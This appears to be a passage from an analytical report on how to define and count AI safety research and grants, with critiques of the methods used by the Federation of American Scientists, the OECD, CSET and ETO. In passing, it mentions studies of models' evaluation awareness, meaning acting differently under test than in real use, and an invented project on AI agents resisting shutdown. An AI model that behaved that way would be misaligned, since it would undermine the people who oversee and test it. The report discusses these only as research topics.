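Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that work on present systems counts as preventing future catastrophe only with an extra premise: that present and future systems are similar enough for the lessons to apply. The same premise gives critics of the object-of-study criterion a stronger argument:

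1. Researchers often develop methods on small or narrow systems, where experiments are cheap.
2. Some of those methods later help to make large general-purpose systems safer.
3. A count that excludes work on small systems therefore misses research that helps to prevent severe harm.

Sparse autoencoders are a good example. A single neuron in a language model tends to respond to many unrelated things, which makes the model hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe the model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features", each ideally representing one concept. It takes a list of activity values *x*, turns it into a much longer list *f* in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuilds an approximation *x̂* from *f*. Training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ·Σ|*f*|. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features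 at once, and λ sets the balance between them.

Sparse codes are older than language models. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field used one to explain how the visual cortex might represent natural images. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied a sparse autoencoder to a one-layer language model. They split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including some for DNA sequences and legal language. Seven months later, in May 2024, Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They extracted up to 34 million features, some of which concerned deception and dangerous content.

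In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than a linear probe, a much simpler tool that takes a weighted sum of a model's internal activity, fitted to separate two kinds of input. The team then gave autoencoders lower priority. Other researchers kept using them, and in 2026 Nayan and colleagues used them to study evaluation awareness inside models of one and four billion parameters. The method clearly transferred in the sense that it runs on large models and finds recognisable concepts in them, but whether it makes those models safer is still disputed.

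A rule based on the test system would have excluded the 2023 work, since a one-layer model can't help anyone do serious harm. A rule based on the target system would include it, because Bricken and colleagues presented it as a step towards understanding much larger models. Using the target system therefore meets the objection whenever the researchers foresee the transfer and say so. It would still exclude the work of Olshausen and Field, who were studying vision. That seems acceptable, because a count of safety spending measures what funders were trying to do when they made the award, and counting all the earlier work behind a useful method would eventually include much of mathematics.

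The target rule has a drawback, though. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that two teams could run similar experiments and only one might present them as relevant to future systems, most likely the team that already believes in catastrophic risk. They call this gatekeeping. Requiring teams to give a reason to expect their results to transfer, rather than just say they hope so, reduces the advantage of knowing the right phrases but doesn't remove it, because a sceptical team may have the same reason and never write it down.

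The success of sparse autoencoders doesn't show how often small-scale methods transfer, because people remember the ones that did. Suppose 40 awards in some year develop methods on small models with language models as the declared target, and five of the methods eventually work on large ones. The test-system count is zero and the target-system count is 40, but an analyst at the time can't know that only five methods will transfer. The target-system count therefore measures effort, and a reader who takes it as a measure of useful results will be far too optimistic.

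Research on evaluation awareness gives reasons both for and against studying small models. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* reports that, in two model families, the layer where a probe best detects awareness moves from late in small models to early in large ones. A team that chose its probe layer using a small model would choose the wrong layer for a large one. But Nayan and colleagues found that probes could still separate tests from real use, with AUROC above 0.98, even after rewording prompts so that the models' own answers fell below chance. A model may carry the relevant signal internally before it shows the behaviour, which is a decent reason to fund work on small models.

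### Dangerous systems that do one thing

Critics can also object that the system condition excludes too much, because severe harm doesn't require a system that can do many things. The "and" rule excludes safeguards for protein-design programs and work on a program that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid, whose failure might black out a region in winter. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) give dangers of this type their own category in the safety literature, "domain-specific risks", with biochemistry, driving and nuclear power as examples.

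Bengio and colleagues address the biological half of this objection through their definition of general-purpose AI, which includes AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of molecules, and Evo 2, which models DNA. They include such models because people can adapt them to many tasks. A model trained to predict the shape of proteins can also help predict how proteins interact or where a small molecule will bind.

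The EU's test for general-purpose models gives a different answer. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion units of DNA. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per unit, training took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations, more than 20 times the European Commission's threshold. But Evo 2 generates DNA, not language, so it doesn't meet the other half of the Commission's indicative criterion. An award to make Evo 2 refuse to design dangerous viruses would therefore pass or fail depending on which official text the analyst used.

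Broadening "general-purpose" to mean "adaptable to many tasks within one science" would cover biology models, but also models for chemistry, weather and materials, most of which have no plausible path to severe harm. The path condition would exclude those, but the system condition would then exclude very little. An analyst could instead keep the narrower meaning and publish a short list of exceptions, such as tools for designing proteins, genomes or toxic chemicals. Readers who disagree with an exception could remove it and recount the grants.

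The grid program is a harder case. It has a clear path to severe harm, and adding one entry to the list would admit it. The reason to leave it out is that power stations, aircraft and railways have had their own safety engineers and regulators for decades, so a count of AI safety grants that included their control software would mostly measure the size of those industries. Even Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), who favor a broad definition, excluded work on safe AI for electrical grids from their collection because it applied to only one domain. Leaving such work out is a decision about what readers want from the total, and it doesn't imply that a blackout is less severe.

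### A broader idea of safety

Unlike the objections so far, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) don't accept that a safety count should be about severe harm. They argue that peer-reviewed research on AI safety mostly addresses practical problems with current systems, in the tradition of safety engineering for aircraft and medicines, and that a definition centred on catastrophe misdescribes the field. They also warn that the narrow framing may drive away researchers who care about safety for other reasons, give the public the idea that safety means only extinction scenarios, and make people who doubt those scenarios resist safety measures in general.

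The finding depends a good deal on the search. Searching titles and abstracts for "robust" will turn up a lot of robustness research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that their search predates much of the work on large language models, and that they left out most preprints and the online forums where part of the field publishes. In 2026 they added 1,397 papers from AI companies, institutes and individual safety researchers, and system misspecification, which includes faulty benchmarks and poor modelling choices, replaced noise and outliers as the largest category. A description of the field seems to depend on whose work is included, so it can't settle whose work belongs.

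Their worries about framing are better founded, but easy to address. An analyst can call the total "research on severe harm from general-purpose AI" instead of "AI safety."

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would probably not be satisfied with a change of label, because they think a field's boundaries affect who gets money and who advises governments. They defend what they call the Safety Conception, under which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. Its main rival, the Catastrophic Conception, restricts the field to catastrophic harms from future systems. They judge the two by how well each explains what safety research has in common and how well each would help reduce harm.

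On the second point, they ask the reader to imagine two research communities, one that ranks projects by how much harm of any kind they are likely to prevent and one that counts only catastrophic harm. They argue that the first will do better, because the second automatically ranks some projects lower even though they would prevent a lot of harm. If work on catastrophe is the most valuable, the first community will fund it anyway.

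The comparison is true almost by definition, because a community that ranks projects correctly by total harm prevented can't gain from a restriction. But real grant panels make mistakes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that technical work is easier to do and to assess on systems that already exist, so panels may favour it even when work on future dangers is worth more. A separate budget or a separate count could correct for that. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also suspect that work on catastrophe will not have more merit than other work. Someone who suspects it has more merit can accept their whole framework and still want to know how much money goes to that work. Ranking by merit requires that information, because the value of another grant depends partly on how many similar grants already exist.

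Their definition is also narrower than a list of topics. They say that work on explaining a decision to the person it affects doesn't necessarily aim to reduce harm, and that much work on accountability aims at justice. The three rules come out like this for five invented awards:

| Award | Topic criterion | Safety Conception | Object-of-study criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat-rust classifier that works on cheap phones | Counts | Probably not: it aims at better crops | Doesn't count |
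| Tool that tells rejected borrowers what to change | Counts | Perhaps not: it aims at fair treatment | Doesn't count |
| Check for racial bias in one hospital's triage program | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Tests of whether a language model refuses reworded weapons questions | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Theory of whether advanced AI agents would resist shutdown | Depends on the keywords | Counts | Counts if the target is general-purpose |

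The real disagreement is over the triage program, and whether a safety total should include harm on that scale. It doesn't come from a keyword problem or an unclear abstract.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 study suggests that the two sides of this dispute have a lot in common. They compared 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers and found common ground on interpretability, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. The two sets of abstracts have become more similar on average, mostly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike. One of the two researchers assigned all the categories alone, from titles and abstracts.

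They describe the divide partly as a competition for attention and funding, and recommend that both sides work on shared problems while openly mapping their disagreements. By that account, leaving fairness grants out of a total without saying so is provocative, and including them without saying so hides the disagreement. Publishing both totals, with the rule used for each, is closer to what they recommend.

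### Harm spread across many people

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also ask whether today's algorithmic bias and a future loss of control over AI could be points on one scale, along which people gradually lose power and agency. If so, some fairness research might meet the severity condition. The best candidate is research on a single general-purpose model that screens job applications for many employers.

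Suppose ten employers each use a different screening tool, and each tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified people, independently of the others. The chance that all ten reject the same qualified applicant is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If all ten instead use the same model, and it makes the same mistakes every time, the chance is one in ten, though each employer's error rate is still 10%. If 1.5 million qualified people apply to all ten, 150,000 of them are rejected by every employer. If each loses $10,000 in wages, the total is $1.5 billion.

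The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that employers can also be worse off when they adopt the same algorithm, because the overall quality of hiring can fall even if the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's alternative.

California's single-incident rule would exclude this, and lost wages may not be property damage. But Bengio and colleagues include some harms that don't happen in a single incident, such as job losses from automation and the weakening of people's capacity to make their own choices. They left out bias partly because a United Nations panel and others cover it, so the omission doesn't imply that they consider bias mild.

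Two objections remain. First, spread-out harm leaves time to notice and repair it, whereas nobody can compensate the dead. That is a fair reason to give spread-out harm less weight, but it assumes somebody is looking across all ten employers, and each employer sees only its own rejections. Second, and more seriously, almost anything becomes severe if we simply add small losses together. A spam filter that takes five extra seconds a day from each of a billion people wastes about 507 million hours a year, worth about $5 billion at $10 an hour. Few people would call research on better spam filters a defence against severe harm.

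A workable rule for diffuse harm would set a minimum loss per person, such as the loss of a job, home or freedom, as well as a minimum total loss. It would also require that one system cause all of the loss within a stated period. The hiring model would meet this rule, but the spam filter would not. The system condition would still apply, so a study of bias in a language model that thousands of employers use could count, while a study of one bank's credit-scoring formula could not. Reasonable analysts will disagree about including such awards, and they can report the grant total with and without them.

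## Topic counts made by keyword and by hand

So far, analysts have counted public AI grants by topic. Some read abstracts and assigned each grant a subject, while others used word lists or a commercial database's labels. The count closest to a total for safety research is in *Trust Issues*, where the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group in Washington, estimated how much of the AI money from NSF's computing directorate went to trustworthy AI in fiscal years 2018 to 2022.

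NSF had published no such figure. It had programmes on the subject, such as Fairness in Artificial Intelligence and Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, but they accounted for only about $20 million a year of the agency's nearly $800 million for AI research. Researchers can also get funding for robustness or fairness work from general programmes, so the analysts had to look at individual awards.

### Sorting 500 abstracts

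The keyword search used NSF's public award search, limited to the computing directorate, with nine terms: "AI", "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "ML", "computer vision", "natural language processing", "NLP", "reinforcement learning" and "RL". It included both active and expired awards. A separate search for each fiscal year returned about 1,000 grants.

The analysts wanted high recall and accepted that many hits would have little to do with AI. They believed the search caught nearly every AI grant in the directorate, but they report no test of this. The nine search terms do not include "neural network" or "deep learning", so the search would miss a project to prove that a neural network behaves safely if the abstract used none of the nine. Few abstracts in the field avoid all nine, so the search probably missed few grants.

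They then gave each hit a random number and kept the 100 lowest from each year, 500 grants in all. After reading the title and abstract, they put each grant in one of seven categories:

| Category | What belongs in it | Example from the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Making AI better at some task, plus shared resources such as computing clusters | A model that sets a record on a vision benchmark |
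| Application | Using existing AI methods on another field's questions | Analysing rainfall and temperature data to test a claim about climate |
| Interpretability | Understanding how a system reaches its decisions | Finding which features of a résumé raise its score in a ranking program |
| Robustness/safety | Reliability under unfamiliar or hostile conditions, and finding ways a system might fail | Training data that teach a vision model useful patterns instead of accidental ones |
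| Fairness | Making the model itself less biased | Training out a racial or gender bias |
| Privacy | Making AI less invasive | An algorithm that learns without private data |
| Other | Anything not focused on AI | Removed before the analysts calculated shares |

Every grant got a primary category, and some also got a secondary or tertiary one. For example, a grant for a method that improves a benchmark score and is easier to interpret would fall under both capabilities and interpretability.

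Grants whose primary category was trustworthy AI received roughly 10% to 15% of the directorate's AI funds each year, with no clear trend. Robustness averaged about 6%, and interpretability and fairness about 2% each. When the analysts also counted grants with a secondary or tertiary aim in one of the four topics, the five-year share rose to about 18%.

The summary and the findings give inconsistent figures for privacy's share of funds. In the summary, it grows from 0.1% to about 5%. In the findings, it grows from under 1% in 2018 to over 6% in 2022, which would make privacy the largest of the four topics that year. The starting figures are compatible but the final ones aren't, and the text doesn't explain the difference.

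### How far off the percentages could be

Removing the non-AI grants shrinks the sample. The analysis doesn't include the number left, but the Federation of American Scientists published the sorted list, so anyone can count them. If half the sample, or 50 grants a year, concerned AI, a 6% share would be three grants.

Three grants are weak evidence about a whole year. The table below gives an exact 95% interval for each sample, which is the range of true shares that could plausibly have produced it. Every grant counts equally, whatever its size.

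| Topic | Grants in one year, out of 50 | 95% interval | Grants in five years, out of 250 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, or fairness (2%) | 1 | 0.1% to 11% | 5 | 0.7% to 4.6% |
| Robustness (6%) | 3 | 1% to 17% | 15 | 3% to 10% |
| All four topics (12%) | 6 | 5% to 24% | 30 | 8% to 17% |

The five-year figures are good enough to show that robustness got a modest share of the money, probably more than fairness did. The single-year figures are too imprecise to show much, and assuming a different number of AI grants doesn't fix this. With 70 AI grants a year, four robustness grants give an interval of about 2% to 14%, and with 30, two grants give about 1% to 22%.

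The analysts chose 100 abstracts a year partly because they didn't expect a sample two or three times as large to change the proportions much. A larger sample might have given the same estimate, but with less uncertainty. If they had read 300 abstracts a year and found nine robustness grants among 150 on AI, the interval for one year would have narrowed to about 3% to 11%.

Small samples also make it hard to find trends. Suppose the true share of grants for trustworthy AI had doubled from 8% in one year to 16% in a later one. With 50 AI grants in each sample, the later sample would show no increase about one time in seven. Finding no clear trend therefore doesn't rule out a substantial one.

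The reported growth in privacy research has the opposite problem, since it may be due to chance. Suppose the sample contained no privacy grants in 2018 and three in 2022. Even if NSF's interest had stayed the same, all three grants would fall in the same year, whether 2018 or 2022, about 24% of the time. High shares in 2020 and 2021 as well would make the growth more convincing. The analysts date the rise to around 2020 and couldn't identify its cause.

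These intervals are also too narrow, because the published shares are shares of money. If 49 AI grants in a sample are worth $500,000 each and one is worth $5 million, the large grant accounts for 17% of the funds. Including or omitting that grant, or classifying it under a different topic, can change a topic's share by more than the entire estimate for robustness. Small shares are also sensitive to grant size. An average grant in a sample of 50 is 2% of the money, so the 0.1% share for privacy would be a single grant a twentieth of the average size.

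### What the sorters decided by judgement

Sampling error can be calculated, but the readers' choices are another source of uncertainty, and the analysts acknowledge that many were judgement calls. They found it especially hard to separate capabilities from applications, because a project may invent a new method to solve a problem in biology. They do not report how often two readers chose the same category.

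The sorters gave secondary categories only to grants that stood out as having several aims. A reader who looked for a second aim in every abstract would probably find more, so the 18% depends on how hard they looked.

Many NSF abstracts describe plans to recruit researchers from under-represented groups. The sorters ignored these passages because they wanted the fairness category to cover the behaviour of models, not the make-up of research teams. This decision had a large effect on later counts. A keyword search for "underrepresented" or "equity" would not have distinguished the two.

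The sorters also joined robustness and safety in one category. The published percentages therefore don't separate the wheat-rust project from the refusals project.

The Federation of American Scientists recommended that NSF consider focusing specifically on making large foundation models (roughly, general-purpose models such as GPT-4) more trustworthy. The sorters recorded each grant's topic but not the system it studied, so NSF couldn't tell from the analysis how much it was already spending on such models. Adding a column for the type of system would have taken little extra work, since someone was already reading every abstract.

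### The OECD's list of terms

Classifying grants by reading them is practical for 500 abstracts, but the OECD wanted to compare AI funding across countries. Its *Measuring the AI content of government‑funded R&D projects* therefore used text mining on 13 funding databases from eight countries and the EU, including those of NSF, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the UK's research councils and the European Commission.

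Its definition of an AI-related project is broad. A project counts if it helps to create AI tools, or if it uses existing ones to make a new contribution to another field, such as medicine. A computer applies the definition through a list of terms, which the team built in six steps, according to their article *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D*:

1. They combined two existing lists of AI terms, one from the NIH's medical subject headings and one from an influential paper.
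2. They used a model called word2vec to turn each term into a list of numbers. Word2vec gives similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts.
3. They did the same for the words in a collection of AI journals, and picked out those whose numbers were close to those of the original terms.
4. They removed candidates that were too ambiguous.
5. They repeated the search and the pruning on the text of the funding databases, to find terms that grant writers use.
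6. They divided the final list into core terms, which clearly refer to AI, and non-core terms, which might not.

An abstract counts as AI-related if it contains at least one core term, such as "machine learning", or at least two non-core terms. "Neural network" is non-core because it can also mean a network of cells in a brain. A neuroscience abstract that mentions a neural network once and contains no other term from the list doesn't count. But an abstract on kidney disease counts even if it only mentions in passing that the team will use machine learning to sort its images.

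The fifth step is a strength because journals and grant abstracts use different vocabulary. Pruning is necessary because word2vec relates words by context rather than meaning. A word such as "statistical" may appear in the same sentences as "machine learning" without identifying an AI project.

A term list also lets the OECD count grants it isn't allowed to see. Some agencies keep their databases confidential, so the team can send them a program to run and receive only the totals. That would be much harder with human readers. But nobody outside the agency could check which abstracts the program had flagged by mistake.

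Science|Business' *EU, NIH, NSF are the world's largest public funders of artificial intelligence* (2021) reports an OECD estimate that AI research funding rose from $207 million in 2001 to almost $3.6 billion in 2019, partly because some databases had no data for the early years. Among agencies with data for all of 2008 to 2018, funding rose about fourfold, from $525 million to $2.2 billion. The article describes pruning by hand but gives no precision or recall, so a reader can't tell how many of the flagged projects a person would have called AI research. It also reports the OECD's caution that the estimate might not accurately reflect the funding, and notes that the figures aren't adjusted for inflation.

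The team divided the total by topic using latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds words that tend to occur together. They then merged the results by hand into 21 topics under five themes: general techniques, fields such as computer vision, medical applications, other applications, and a mixed theme that covers education, training and social impact. There is no theme for safety. The method finds groups of words that are common in the text, so it can include a small subject in a larger one, and an analyst who wants to count a rare kind of project has to search for it specifically.

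The OECD has since tried a classifier instead of a term list. To count funding by societal goal, Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals*, trained it on researchers' own assessments of which goals their work served. These labels come from people who know the projects well, but similar labels for AI safety would depend on what each researcher thinks safety means.

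### Grants labelled by a commercial database

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, used existing labels instead of building a list. In *Spurring Science*, Schoeberl and Dohmen (2023) took 235,692 US federal grants with start dates between January 2017 and May 2023 from Dimensions, a commercial database of research information. Dimensions assigns each grant a field with a proprietary tool. CSET counted the 19,459 grants in the field "Artificial Intelligence and Image Processing" as AI grants.

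Outsiders can't inspect the proprietary labeling tool, and the field combines AI with image processing, so it can include projects that may involve no AI, such as one to sharpen microscope images. CSET therefore reviewed a random sample of 200 grants. It compared each grant's title and description with the funder, recipient, amount and field in the database, and judged that the labels largely matched.

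The check is reassuring, but it is weak evidence about the AI label alone. Only about 8% of the grants are in the AI field, so a random sample of 200 would contain around 16 of them. Even if the reviewers found all 16 correct, the true precision could be as low as 79%. If none of the other 184 grants was really about AI, up to 2% of all the grants outside the field could still be AI grants that the tool missed. That is about 4,300 grants, which would put recall at about 82%. Drawing 200 grants from the AI field and another 200 from the rest would have given better estimates of both precision and recall.

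Schoeberl and Dohmen acknowledge other errors. Agencies report their grants unevenly, and the software that matches names to organisations sometimes fails, especially with abbreviations. The database also listed some grants under the Department of Defense as a whole, which doesn't award competitive grants itself, so the researchers needed a "miscellaneous" category. They removed state bodies by hand but kept the American Institute for Cancer Research, a private charity, in their list of federal agencies.

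The counts differ most in their trends. CSET found that AI grants made up a steady 8% to 9% of federal grants each year and about 8% of the money from 2017 to 2022. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), federal spending on AI grants rises from about $0.4 billion in 2019 to about $3.4 billion in 2022. Some of the gap comes from method, since CSET dates a grant's money to its first year, while Stanford's researchers add up payments committed after AI first appears in an award. But timing alone seems unlikely to explain the difference between a steady share and an eightfold rise, so the two teams are probably counting different sets of projects.

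The total number of AI grants is uncertain too. CSET's figures include 8,800 AI grants from NSF, or nearly 1,400 a year. The *Trust Issues* search found only about 1,000 a year in the computing directorate, and the analysts rejected many of those. Either much of NSF's AI research sits in its other directorates, or the Dimensions label covers many more grants than a human reader would count as AI. A safety share of 10% is hard to interpret if the AI total could be off by a factor of two.

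### A keyword list that outsiders checked

Few analysts publish both their keywords and the grants they flagged, which makes it hard to measure how often keyword searches misclassify grants. The Senate Commerce Committee published both. In October 2024, its Republican staff reported that NSF had spent over $2 billion on projects that promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The committee released the full list of grants in February 2025 in *Cruz-Led Investigation Uncovers $2 Billion in Woke DEI Grants at NSF*. Several people then read the grants on the list.

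The staff began with 699 keywords and phrases, and narrowed the grants in stages:

| Stage | Grants left |
|---|---|
| NSF grants awarded from 20 January 2021 to 4 April 2024 | 32,198 |
| The description contains a keyword | 29,099 |
| It contains more than one | 25,981 |
| A spreadsheet formula finds a qualifying phrase, such as "cultural bias" | 12,295 |
| It finds more than one | 6,580 |
| Staff remove scientific uses of words such as "black" and "barrier" | 3,514 |
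| Staff read 1,461 grants and remove 31 | 3,483 |

In the first stage, the keywords flagged 90% of all grants. Many of the keywords are ordinary words, such as "status", "historically" and "institutional". Requiring a second keyword only reduced the share to 81%, because a long abstract is likely to contain several common words by chance.

The staff rejected only 2% of the grants they read, which suggests that the list was almost entirely accurate, but the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science* found it much less accurate. Its author read 100 grants drawn at random from the list and judged that 40 fitted the label, 20 were borderline and 40 didn't fit. Precision was therefore 40% (95% interval 30% to 50%), or 60% with the borderline cases included.

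One reader's opinion on a political label isn't a gold standard, but the gap between 98% and 40% is too wide to come from a few hard cases. The author estimates that about 90% of the false positives were ordinary science projects with a sentence about outreach to women or minorities. One project studied the security of small devices that run without batteries, and its abstract ended with a promise of school visits. That grant belongs on the list if a single sentence is enough to put a grant in the class, but not if the class depends on what the researchers will study.

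The House Science Committee Democrats, who wrote a report attacking the list, agree that most of the flags came from such passages. They are partisan, but their explanation is consistent with the law. Congress requires NSF to consider the "broader impacts" of every proposal, and wider participation in science is one of the goals that applicants may choose. The *Trust Issues* sorters had decided to skip these passages.

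Applicants can also inflate counts of AI safety grants by adding a sentence about safety to routine work. Funders encourage such sentences when they list trustworthiness among their priorities, and *Trust Issues* recommended that NSF ask every AI applicant for a statement about trustworthiness. If NSF had done so, a keyword search for "trustworthy" would soon have flagged nearly all its AI grants.

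Words with two meanings were the other common problem. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, used one of the models behind ChatGPT to check the grant descriptions on the list for political themes, then read many of the grants, especially those where the model found none. Its reporters found a study of how mint plants "diversify", and a biosensor project in which "POC" meant point of care, not people of color. These examples show how keywords fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because the reporters were looking for mistakes.

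Research on AI has this problem too. The committee's list includes "biased", "biases", "discriminate" and "discrimination". In machine learning, an estimate is biased if it is wrong on average, and a classifier can discriminate between cats and dogs. Searching for fairness research with these words will also pick up a lot of ordinary statistics research.

Some errors come from the grant records. ProPublica reporters found that one project on flooding had probably made the list because of a standard description of its funding programme, which also appeared in more than two dozen other grants. House Science Committee Democrats found that 14% of the descriptions on the list were duplicates. NSF often gives each university in a joint project its own award with the same abstract, so a count of awards can count a three-university project three times. This usually doesn't affect the dollar total,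 since each university has its own amount.

Reading the abstracts would fix most of these mistakes, and it takes less time than one might expect. Astral Codex Ten took an hour to go through 100 grants and estimated 34 hours for the whole list. At that speed, one person could read all of the roughly 5,000 hits in the *Trust Issues* search in 50 hours, which would eliminate the sampling error. Answering six questions about each grant would take several times longer, but still only weeks.

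Reading abstracts by hand can't correct for changes to their wording. According to *Still funded, no longer counted* (2026), in March 2025 the NIH told its staff to have "DEI language" removed from awards that didn't support DEI activities. Those projects could continue with different wording, and a later keyword count would miss them. The NIH introduced an automatic screen in December 2025, which checks applications against at least 235 terms, according to a June 2026 report.

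AI fairness research is the most likely of the four topics to be affected by this. NSF used the committee's keywords in its own review of grants in early 2025, according to the House Science Committee Democrats. NSF later told applicants not to avoid particular words, but someone who studies bias in hiring software still has an obvious reason to write "systematic error" instead of "bias". A fall in fairness grants after 2025 could therefore reflect less research, different wording or both. An analyst who saves a copy of each abstract on the day of the award can detect later edits, but not words that applicants avoided from the start.

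## Machine classification of papers from titles and abstracts

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET, wanted to track AI safety papers worldwide. Keyword searches are too brittle for this, according to ETO's *New features*, and experts can sort a few dozen papers by hand but not millions. ETO therefore trained software to classify papers as the experts would.

A separate project in 2026 had a language model read the title and abstract of every paper accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences. ETO also uses titles and abstracts, which are much the same material a grant analyst has. ETO's rule is close to the topic criterion, while the conference project's is closer to the object-of-study criterion.

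### ETO's definition of safety

ETO defines AI safety research as work focused on ensuring that AI systems perform their intended functions "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". The definition covers any AI system and sets no minimum size of harm, so work on the wheat-rust classifier from the earlier examples would probably qualify. Its developers want it to work on photographs unlike those it was trained on, which is a problem ETO lists under robustness.

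ETO also counts explainability, undesired bias, alignment with human values, the monitoring and control of AI systems, and testing in the places where people use them. It includes bias because it assumes that developers don't intend what a reasonable outsider would condemn, so a credit-scoring program that illegally discriminates has failed at its intended function.

ETO excludes most privacy-preserving machine learning. It treats the topic as a question of how developers obtain their data, which matters for safety only if it directly affects how the finished system behaves. The Federation of American Scientists counted privacy as one of its four trustworthy-AI topics, so the two totals differ in scope.

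Some of ETO's detailed rules would help a grant reader:

- Safety has to be the main subject. A short impact statement in an otherwise unrelated article isn't enough.
- Using AI against a danger that exists independently of it, such as crime or computer intrusion, doesn't count. This would exclude the invented project that summarises near-misses at airports.
- If an article's subject or its relevance to AI is unclear, the reader leaves it out.

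ETO's definition covers many topics, but another of its rules excludes some research on very large harms. ETO counts only side effects that result directly from what a deployed system does, so it would exclude an article on how widespread AI might eventually destabilise governments. Research on severe harm therefore can't be counted as a simple subset of the research ETO counts.

ETO says the definition is "broad by design" and that people with longer-term concerns may have a different body of research in mind. In an earlier brief, CSET called AI safety a "fuzzy catch-all" and searched only for robustness, interpretability and reward learning (teaching a system what people want from it). When ETO's first results came out, Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* noted that some people in the field had criticised extending the term to subjects such as bias,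 while others had praised it.

*TAI safety bibliographic database*, a list compiled by hand, used a much stricter rule. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. One compiler called robustness papers by Dan Hendrycks "very borderline" and said he would probably leave them out if he were classifying them again. He thought the work was good but would have happened even if nobody were worried about transformative AI. An annotator would struggle to judge that kind of motive from an abstract.

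### Turning the definition into software

According to ETO's *Documentation* of its article database, ETO staff built the classifier by first reading the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marking each one as safety research or not. They added 15,000 unmarked AI articles and wrote 83 "labelling functions", small rules that each vote on whether an article is about safety. An invented example is a rule that votes yes if the abstract contains "adversarial example".

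ETO kept only functions with a precision of at least 74% on the articles it used for development. On average, about five functions voted on each article, and their votes conflicted on roughly one article in ten. ETO combined the votes into provisional labels and trained a statistical model on those labels. It then ran the model on the English-language AI articles in its database.

Of the 83 functions, 69 looked for keywords, text patterns or dates. The method therefore still uses a word list, but no single word decides the outcome. The date rules are more worrying, because ETO mentions publication year as a clue it expected to help separate safety work from other work. If a recent date counted as evidence that an article was about safety, ETO may have built some of the growth in safety research into the provisional labels. It could measure this effect by removing the date rules and retraining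 the model.

On a separate validation set, the classifier's precision was 73.1% and its recall was 79.8%. CSET researchers also independently labeled 256 of the articles a second time and agreed with the first reader on 75%. If both readers labeled a third of the articles as safety research, they would agree on 56% by chance, so 75% is a little less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Some of the classifier's apparent errors must be articles that two people would also have labeled differently.

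The validation scores also say little about precision in ordinary use, where safety articles are much rarer. ETO reports an average score across both classes, from which it follows that about 31% of the validation articles were safety research. Scaled to 1,000 articles, the results look like this:

| | Classifier says safety | Classifier says not safety |
|---|---|---|
| Staff say safety (309) | 247 | 62 |
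| Staff say not safety (691) | 91 | 600 |

The classifier wrongly flagged 91 of the 691 articles that were not about safety, or 13%. At that rate, it would label at least 13% of all AI research as safety research. ETO's actual estimates are 2% to 3%, so the classifier must wrongly flag a much smaller share of ordinary AI articles. That makes sense, because ETO chose some of the articles for staff to read from safety-related conferences and workshops, where articles are harder to classify.

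But the precision over the whole database could be higher or lower than 73%. Suppose the classifier flags 3% of all AI articles. If it wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary ones, about a third of the articles it flags are mistakes. If it wrongly flags 0.2%, about one in fifteen are. Analysts would need to read a random sample of flagged articles to know which is closer.

Recall has a similar complication, because an article must first pass ETO's separate test for being about AI. Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020) measured a recall of 85% and a precision of 83% for an early version of that test, trained on the subject tags that researchers give their own papers. If the current version is about as good and the two classifiers' errors are independent, about 68% of safety articles would pass both (0.85 × 0.80).

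### What ETO finds

ETO has published three sets of estimates for overlapping periods.

| Years covered | Safety articles | Share of AI research | Articles with US authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 2% | 40% |
| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 2% | 30% |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | Just under 3% | 21% |

The first two rows are from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* and *Still a drop in the bucket*. The last row is based on two calculations. ETO's current country table lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles.

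The American figures can't all be right. Thirty per cent of 45,000 is 13,500 articles for 2018–2023, but the next edition gives fewer than 12,000 for 2019–2024. The total should have risen, because the later period replaces 2018 with 2024 and ETO finds that American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. ETO says it has since improved its data on authors' affiliations, which probably explains most of the drop. The rise from 2% to nearly 3% may also reflect changes in the data, since ETO has changed its underlying sources. ETO also warns that the latest two years in its database may be materially incomplete.

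The trend is more reliable within one edition. ETO found that the number of safety articles grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, but they remained a small share of AI research because the rest of the field was growing as well.

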